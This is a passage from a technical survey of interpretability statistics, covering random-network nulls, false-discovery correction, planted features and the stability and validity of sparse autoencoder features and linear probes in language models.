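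1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures the strength of the finding, such as the probe's accuracy on unseen data.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Make $B$ copies of the network with fresh random weights. Repeat the whole analysis on each, including fitting the probe, and record $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.
4. Compute the p-value

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

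Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network among the draws and keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, because a tie with even one raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095.

Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 20 random networks on three probing tasks. The first was the film-review task on which an untrained BERT had beaten chance. They averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and fitted a linear probe at every layer. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks.

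This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. This version of BERT has 768-dimensional activations, so each probe had almost as many weights as training sentences (900), and the scores were probably noisy. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers.

The second task was to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. The trained network seemed to do very well compared with always guessing the most common tag. When random networks were the baseline instead, the effect sizes (score differences relative to their spread) were much smaller, and only the differences in the middle layers remained significant.

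In the third task, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, which already explained about 12 percent of the variation. By the final layers, the trained network beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The test can therefore confirm learned structure as well as reject false findings.

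The choice of random network determines what the test compares. Keeping the trained word vectors tests what the layers above them learned, and randomising everything tests all learning at once. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained copy, or rotating the activations at random. A rotation can test claims about single neurons, but it cannot serve as a null for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and score exactly the same.

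### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For some of the random networks, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and for others they used the models' weights from before training. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

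To score each feature, Llama-3.1-70B described it from the texts where it was most active, then used the description to judge which highlighted words in other examples really activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. A high average interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a large model learned those features.

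Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, while in random networks most features stayed tied to one token or a few. This suggests that, in the mixtures Shafran and colleagues fitted, Llama's regions for themes such as films are better candidates for learned structure than Gemma's regions for single words such as "in". Fitting the same mixtures to random copies of both models would test this directly.

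Random copies that match the scale of the trained weights are also a stricter null than the models' own starting weights, because in these experiments they resembled the trained networks more closely. A researcher who used only the starting weights for comparison could therefore mistake a difference in scale for learned structure.

### A positive result may be true of the data

One can object that an SAE makes no mistake when it finds features in a random network, because the features may really be there. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features from a dictionary $D$, plus some noise, and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$:

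$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad \Longrightarrow \quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The output $Wx$ has the same sparse coefficients $z$ as the input, but along new directions, so an SAE that recovers $z$ from $Wx$ has described the activations correctly. The architecture may also add sparsity. In toy experiments, random two-layer networks produced outputs that an SAE could describe sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise.

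The objection is sound, but it applies only to conclusions about training. If a BERT with random weights also groups dates together, dates may still form a distinct group in the trained BERT's activations, but there is less reason to believe that BERT learned to group them.

How much meaningful structure SAEs find in a random network also depends on the inputs. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. They suggest that rare words already correspond to meaningful concepts in language, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A researcher who studies images or protein sequences should therefore run a new random-weights test rather than rely on the results for text.

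### Freezing part of the probe at random

The probe itself can also be randomized. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder, which holds the feature directions, fixed at random values or kept close to them. A fully trained SAE should do much better than these baselines on any measure that reliably shows an SAE has learned meaningful features.

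The main comparison uses the best frozen baseline for each measure. The baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability and the trained SAE scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how accurately the single most relevant feature predicts a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The causal editing test changes one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. The baseline scored 0.73 on this test and the trained SAE scored 0.72.

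The results for the separate baselines are more mixed. They come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, of which 160 were active on average.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
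| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the rest is weak evidence that the baselines perform equally well. Even so, the baselines change how a score should be interpreted. In sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.50, the trained SAE beats guessing by 0.22, but an SAE with random directions also beats it by 0.19.

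The baseline that does best in causal editing is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can learn while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In 2,304 dimensions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 would reflect substantial learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point is extremely unlikely to have a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true feature, but that doesn't rule out this learning. The encoder can also learn when each feature should be active. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner null for claims about directions, and it does clearly worse in causal editing.

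### Data with only one group

For a mixture model, the null should be data with no groups. The analyst draws as many points as there are activations from a single Gaussian with the activations' mean and covariance, then fits the same mixture model with the same $K$. The fit to these ungrouped points is usually far from zero.

For example, suppose we draw points from a one-dimensional Gaussian, split them at the mean, and replace each point with the average of its half. This explains $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of the variance, although there is only one group. The same procedure explains 68 percent for two equal groups whose centres are 2 standard deviations apart, and 81 percent for groups 4 apart. An analyst who reports only the 68 percent seems to have strong evidence for two groups, even though a single group gives 64 percent.

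Beating this null shows only that the data are not a single Gaussian. In a likelihood-based test, the single Laplace group for which BIC gave the wrong answer would beat this null too. The synthetic points also have no text attached, so the null can't be used to test whether a language model would find themes in the resulting regions.

| Null | What stays the same | Claim it tests | Explanation still open after beating it |
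|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and fitted categories | The categories match the annotation better than chance | A shortcut that the shuffling destroyed, such as word identity |
| Random weights | Inputs, architecture and method | Training produced the structure | The network does not use it |
| Random directions | Network, inputs and the rest of the probe | The learned directions improve the score | Other learned directions would do as well |
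| One Gaussian with matched covariance | Mean, covariance and number of points | There is more structure than the covariance describes | One skewed, curved or heavy-tailed group |

### Correct for the search

Structure-finding probes produce thousands of candidates, and researchers tend to report the best ones. If 1,000 features have no relation to sentiment and a researcher tests each at a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance, and the strongest of those can look impressive. The table gives the largest correlation expected between a yes-or-no label and any of 73,728 unrelated features, assuming the features are independent and roughly Gaussian.

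| Labelled examples | Largest correlation expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 |

Choosing the feature on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes this inflation. But a large dictionary has a second advantage, which remains on fresh examples. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to point partly towards a concept, so they will correlate with it on new examples too. Sparse probing therefore also needs the random-direction null.

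When a researcher cares mainly about the best candidate, the null distribution should come from the same search. The researcher shuffles the labels, scores every feature, keeps the highest score, and repeats this many times. The best score on the real labels has to exceed nearly all of these maxima. This method also handles correlated features, for which the simpler Bonferroni correction (dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests) is too strict.

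Correcting for tests on several layers requires many more random networks. A Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, and reaching a p-value that small takes at least 239 random networks instead of 20. The researcher can avoid the correction by comparing the trained network's highest score over all layers with each random network's highest score, which is a single test.

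To select many features at once, researchers usually control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they keep. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share. It keeps that finding and all those before it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a related method based on knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label, and a real feature has to outperform its copy clearly. Of 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M, 129 passed as relevant to sentiment at $q = 0.1$, which means that around 13 of them could be false.

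This guarantee requires an accurate model of the features' distribution, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which is doubtful because SAE features are zero most of the time. The test is also narrower than the title's question about which features are "real". It measures only whether a feature carries information about sentiment, so features from a random network could pass too.

Researchers search over layers, settings and training runs as well as features, and a fair null gets the same number of attempts. Fu and Lapata kept the trained version whose states matched the most grammatical tags, so they should have selected their random version the same way. The headline comparison by Korznikov and colleagues favours the null instead, because it compares one trained SAE with the best of several baselines on each measure.

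### Planted features

A probe that finds no false structure may still miss most of the real structure. To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues created synthetic 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with an average of 20 features active in each. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so their main settings matched those used to create the data.

In the simpler version, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other popular designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded on the same data, the other designs did not fail for lack of information in the data.

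In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. The three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features and TopK recovered 43 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. They recovered almost only the most common features. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the concept, especially if the concept is rare.

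These percentages don't carry over directly to language models. The synthetic activations had 20 active features per 100 dimensions, whereas the Gemma SAEs had 160 for 2,304, or about 7 per 100. The synthetic features therefore overlapped more, which made them harder to separate. The synthetic features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in text. On real activations, TopK lost its advantage, and its frozen baselines again stayed close to the trained version.

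*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides larger synthetic data with correlations and hierarchies among the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it, TopK again recovered the features best. With 20 active features, its average best cosine with the true directions was 0.64, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK. Explained variance was 0.90 for TopK and 0.80 for BatchTopK, a difference that gave little indication of how much worse BatchTopK was at recovering the features.

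In a smaller synthetic test, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly, but only for a middle range of the sparsity penalty. A researcher who plants structure should therefore use the same settings as on the real network, or the same rule for choosing them, because otherwise the results apply to a different probe.

Researchers can also use planted features to test the measures they use to judge SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked several scores from a standard suite against the known quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data. The controls included SAEs with random weights and an ideal SAE that contained the true features. Two scores failed. One measures how well removing features erases an unwanted association from a classifier, and it was higher for worse SAEs when many features were removed. The other measures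 whether removing features damages only the intended classifier. On a real model, both scores fell during training when 500 features were removed, as if training made the SAE worse.

### Known concepts in written text

Synthetic activations have known features, but their structure is simpler than a language model's. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 English sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and ran them through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers did not know how the networks arranged these concepts. Linear probes confirmed that each concept could be read from the activations.

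They then made two concepts increasingly correlated in the probes' and SAEs' training data, for example by including more sentences that were both positive and about science. For each concept, they found the feature that correlated with it most strongly in a separate test set. An ideal method would score equally well however correlated the concepts were in training.

| Method | Result as the correlation rises |
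|---|---|
| Linear probes, trained on labels | Steady up to about 0.5, then worse; best of all methods up to 0.9 |
| SpaDE | Steady up to about 0.5, then worse |
| SSAE, trained on differences between paired sentences | Steady up to 1.0 |

The result for SSAEs at 1.0 needs careful interpretation because, as Mueller and colleagues note, no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. Pairs of sentences that differ in known ways can supply extra information, but researchers often lack such pairs for ordinary text. The labelled probes' clear lead over most SAEs suggests that anyone who already knows which concept to look for should train a probe on it.

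Even when the SAEs found a concept, they usually split it across several features. Most features responded to only one concept, but predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. The researchers had built the sentences from four concepts, and counting features would greatly overestimate that number.

Mueller and colleagues also used the known concepts to check interventions, and found that features that track one concept in the input can still change several in the output. They increased the feature most correlated with one concept, then divided the effect on that concept by the summed effects on unrelated ones. For ReLU SAEs on Pythia-70M, with a training correlation of 0.1, the average ratio was 0.29, so the side effects together were more than three times the intended effect. TopK SAEs did better, at 0.84.

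## Refit the probe and compare what it finds

Since a real network has no planted features to check a probe against, researchers can instead fit the probe to the same network again and compare the two results. If a category appears in one fit but not the other, it depends on something other than the network.

A thorough refit varies four things, ideally one at a time so that the cause of any change is clear:

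- the seed, a number that sets random choices such as the probe's starting weights and the order of the data
- the data sample, for instance by using two sets of documents that do not overlap
- the size, meaning the number of components or features
- the form, for instance a ReLU SAE instead of a TopK one

The researcher then matches the features or components of the two fits and reports how many appear in both. Most published studies change only the starting weights and use the same data in the same order for every run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that such runs are easier to match, so the published match rates are probably higher than a full refit would give.

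### Two ways to match, and a threshold

Researchers usually match SAE features by the cosine between their decoder directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B, even if another feature already has that partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner of its own and chooses the pairs with the highest total cosine, which a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose two features in each run have these cosines:

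| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. If a feature returns when its match has a cosine of at least 0.7, both features return. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their cosines total 1.2, compared with 0.9 for pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Only A1 then returns.

The choice of matching rule rarely matters when the SAEs are the same size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched features shared 98 percent of their combined members. The choice matters a great deal when the sizes differ. If one SAE is twice as large as the other, one-to-one matching can find partners for at most half of the larger SAE's features, so nearest-neighbour matching in both directions is more informative.

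The usual threshold of 0.7 is a strict test against chance. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, no match reached 0.7. The threshold is still a lenient definition of "the same feature", since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart. The share of features that match also depends heavily on the threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 50 million activations from the language model Qwen3-8B with one trained on 500 million. The two shared 73 percent of their features at a threshold of 0.3, 49 percent at 0.5 and 18 percent at 0.7.

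### Similar directions can behave differently

A decoder direction describes what a feature adds to the reconstruction, but not when the feature is active or how strongly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features also have the same effect on a network, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

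12, 41 or 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and SAE size. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. Almost no pair passed in the controls, which included SAEs with random decoder directions and SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations.

A formula from the same study helps explain the failures. At the edited layer, the relative squared difference between two features' contributions is

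$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activity across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $r = 1$ and both cosines are 0.9, the difference is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is over the limit of 0.25. Two features can therefore look very similar by either measure and still make clearly different contributions. When Li used this formula in place of the full test, it gave the wrong verdict for at most 1.3 percent of pairs on the main test images, so it is a cheap check to run alongside decoder matching.

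Lim and colleagues found better agreement in Pythia-70M. For features that returned in every run, the median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar direction. The matches were active on the same words and were not just neighbouring directions, but the test does not show that they have the same effect on Pythia's output.

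### How many features return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. A feature counted as shared only if encoder matching and decoder matching both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

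They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of a typical run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, only 1.3 percent ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. The chance must therefore vary greatly between features, which the average doesn't show.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about the same language model. Their TopK SAEs had a mean matched cosine of 0.80 across runs. Part of the disagreement arises because they used smaller SAEs at a different place in the model, ignored the encoder, and averaged the cosines instead of counting those above a threshold.

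They also found that the rarest features were the least reliable, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 to their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. The average over a whole dictionary is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of an SAE's feature for a rare concept.

### A return rate for each feature

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how reliably each individual feature returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, with 16,384 features each, of which 64 were active at a time. The runs differed only in their starting weights. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. If that number is $X$, the estimated chance of return is

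$$\hat p = \frac{X}{95}$$

The average rate was about 0.75, but relatively few features were near it. Many returned in almost every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In two tables for this layer, they report 45 and 52 percent of features as stable and 8 and 10 percent as unstable.

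A return rate is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. With $n$ comparisons, the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0 and 1, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. A feature that returns in 71 of 95 runs has an estimated rate of 0.75 and an interval from 0.65 to 0.82. The table shows how much less a few runs can establish.

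| Returns | Estimated rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 to 1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| 71 of 95 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| 95 of 95 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

Lim and colleagues mostly used three SAEs and called a feature stable if it also appeared in the other two. This is enough to estimate the share of stable features in a dictionary, but it is weak evidence about any single feature. The share fell as they allowed more active features per activation ($k$), from 64 percent at $k = 64$ to 56 percent at $k = 128$ and 3 percent at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$ most features never activated, but only about 16 percent of those that did were stable.

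### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much the SAE relies on its unstable features. They set randomly chosen features to zero and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed GPT-2's activations. They then put these reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. Because unstable features are active on only 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one.

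Removing unstable features did little damage even at this ratio, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features contained the word "substring" 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "Tro" or "cran", while stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

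Unstable features still seem to help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but during training some of its stable features drifted towards directions that recur less often.

### Subspaces that return without their features

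Two runs can find the same subspace of activation space even if none of their individual features match. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No cosine similarity between the runs' features exceeds 0.67, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and the second is a rotation of the first, much like rotated loadings in factor analysis.

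To look for this pattern in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the unstable directions of run $s$ in a matrix $X_s$. They then projected them onto the $r$ main dimensions of the unstable directions in another run, $a$, and measured how much of their squared length remained:

$$\frac{\|P_a X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

$P_a$ is the projection, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the three-feature example, the result is 1. In GPT-2, the dimensions from another run did almost as well as the run's own.

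This is good evidence of shared structure when $r$ is small, but weaker evidence when $r$ is large, because a random subspace with $r$ of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would retain $r/768$ of the squared length on average. The unstable features occupy about 500 dimensions by the researchers' measure, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. The runs also used the same activations, so some of the overlap might reflect the overall covariance of the data. Repeating the measurement on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how much.

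SAE features can be unstable across runs when the true directions share a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, so this dictionary fails the uniqueness condition for sparse codes. Because the 20 directions were planted, their instability suggests that an SAE may fail to find the right axes even though they exist.

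### Change the data

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million activations. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B under the same strict rule for shared features that Paulo and Belrose used.

| Training activations | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
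| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These differences barely showed up in the fit. On a measure of how well the reconstructions preserve Gemma's predictions, where 1 is perfect, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored on average only 0.007 lower than those trained on 500 million.

These percentages should be compared with the overlap between two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations with different seeds, which would also be incomplete. The percentages may also be too high, because the SAEs being compared seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Different starting weights would probably have lowered the overlap.

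More data doesn't remove instability entirely. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off near 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge to the same features as the training data grows, if the data determine a unique set of features and training finds the best solution.

### Change the size of the dictionary

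Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2. They added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the feature had duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured.

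Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the next smaller one. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was also clearly higher where this feature was active, so the smaller SAE had missed something.

A larger SAE dictionary can split a smaller one's broad features into narrower ones or merge its features, as well as add new ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate merging with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, activating "blue" and "square" for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, although they contain no new information.

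They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first to look for merged features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE's decompositions explained 55 percent of the variance in the first SAE's feature directions. Another language model, given the descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. The parts are informative, but they come from another SAE with its own sparsity requirement and a size the researchers chose. They show that the Einstein feature can be divided, but they don't show that GPT-2 assembles it from those parts.

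Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Size also has no consistent effect on stability. With four times as many features, the share of unstable features at layer 7 fell from 8 to 5 percent in GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 percent in Pythia-160M.

### Two readings of instability

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features a model really uses. If so, when two runs produce different features, there may be no fact about which set is right. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the runs often recover the same real subspace and differ only in their axes within it.

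The second reading explains the overlap between runs better, but its supporters do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. Limited capacity may also make features unstable. Song and colleagues planted 800 features and trained SAEs with room for only 80. The SAEs' features had a mean cosine of 0.75 with the planted ones but only 0.60 with each other, partly because no run could represent everything. Too much capacity can also cause disagreement. When they planted 80 features and gave the SAEs room for 160, the SAEs matched the planted features at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, because they used the spare features differently.

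If refitting recovers the same subspace but not the same features, the researcher can describe the subspace and leave its axes unnamed. If it recovers neither, a larger dictionary may help when the dictionary has too little capacity, though the planted-structure tests suggest trying a smaller one as well. A feature that still does not reappear is best treated as one run's way of dividing the data.

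### A stable result can still be an artefact

Every refit of a probe makes the same assumptions, so it can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a researcher uses k-means to split a single Gaussian cloud, three times as long as it is wide, into two clusters. Cutting across the long axis explains nine times as much variance as cutting across a short one, so nearly every run will return the same two halves, although the cloud has no groups. In a round cloud, the cut would change from run to run. The clusters are stable because the cloud is elongated, so their stability is not evidence of separate groups.

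The merged features may be a similar case. If sparsity favours a single feature for "blue square", it does so in every run. Changing the form of the probe tests more of its assumptions, so a feature that appears in TopK, ReLU and SpaDE dictionaries is better supported than one that appears in 96 TopK runs. However, all three designs still assume that an activation is a sparse sum.

A network with random weights is a useful control here too. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds, while automatic interpretability scores could remain high. In this setting, the SAE's assumptions and the text were not enough to produce the stability found in the trained network. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one more reliably than interpretability scores did, although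 this doesn't show that any particular stable feature is a unit of GPT-2's computation.

Stability is also a poor target to optimise by itself, because a more restrictive probe can be more stable but describe the data less well. In GPT-2, at similar sparsity, a ReLU SAE had 81 percent stable features and explained 83 percent of the variance, while a TopK SAE had 52 percent stable features and explained 89 percent.

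### Picking the most consistent run

Selecting runs or settings for their agreement can hide the variation that a refit should reveal. Suppose three of five runs put dates in a separate class and the other two merge them with numbers. The agreement score is 0.9 between runs of the same kind and 0.3 between runs of different kinds. A run with separate dates then has an average agreement of 0.60 with the other four, and a run with merged dates has 0.45. Michael and colleagues ran latent subclass learning five times and kept the run that agreed best with the rest. In this example, that method would always select a run with separate dates, and a reader who saw only that run would not learn that two of the five merged dates with numbers.

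Choosing among settings has a similar effect. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each SAE design and kept the one whose three runs agreed most. Their score of 0.80 supports their claim that high consistency is achievable, but it may overestimate the consistency of a typical SAE. If ten settings all had a true consistency of 0.75 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.02, the highest of the ten scores would average about 0.78.

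A researcher can avoid this inflation by choosing the settings first and then measuring consistency on runs with new seeds. If the final analysis has to use a single run, the researcher can still report how often each named category reappeared across the other runs, counting those in which it was missing.

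## Establish what a discovered category or direction measures

A category can appear in every refit and still be mislabeled. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses two simple scores to show why high accuracy does not rule this out.

Let $T$ be the concept that a probe should measure, and let $N$ be a nuisance, a different attribute that is correlated with the concept in the data. In restaurant reviews, $T$ could be praise for the service and $N$ praise for the food. If each is either 0 or 1, compare

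$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

Under $s_2$, reviews that praise the service score at least 1, and all others score at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive above every negative and have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes $s_2$ by $\alpha$ and leaves $s_1$ the same.

### Accuracy can favour the wrong score

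Real scores are noisy, and noise can make the mixed score look better than the pure one. Suppose both scores have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, and $\alpha$ is also 0.4. The table gives their AUROC for praise of the service.

| How often the two opinions agree | $T$ with noise | $T + 0.4N$ with noise |
|---|---|---|
| In 90 percent of reviews | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| In 50 percent of reviews | 0.96 | 0.94 |
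| Never | 0.96 | 0.86 |

When opinions about the food and the service usually agree, the opinion about the food helps predict the opinion about the service, so a score that mixes the two is more accurate. A researcher who picks the most accurate probe on such data will tend to pick one that relies partly on the opinion about the food, which the probe isn't meant to measure.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

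Klein measured this reliance in two frozen language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of the four settings used 70 linear probes per model, which differed in layer, fitting method and regularisation. The target and the nuisance agreed in 90 percent of training examples.

Klein then compared each probe's scores before and after edits intended to change only the nuisance. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, for example, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. A probe's sensitivity is the average change in score divided by the average gap between the two target classes, so a sensitivity of 1 means changing the gender moves the score as far as changing the occupation. For $s_2$, the sensitivity is $\alpha$.

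Two language models judged the edits, and Klein kept only those both accepted. One of the judges had also written most of the edits, so this filter was not fully independent. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, changed the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

The table covers only probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, to within 0.01 AUROC.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
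|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service, restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion, product reviews | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion, product reviews | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

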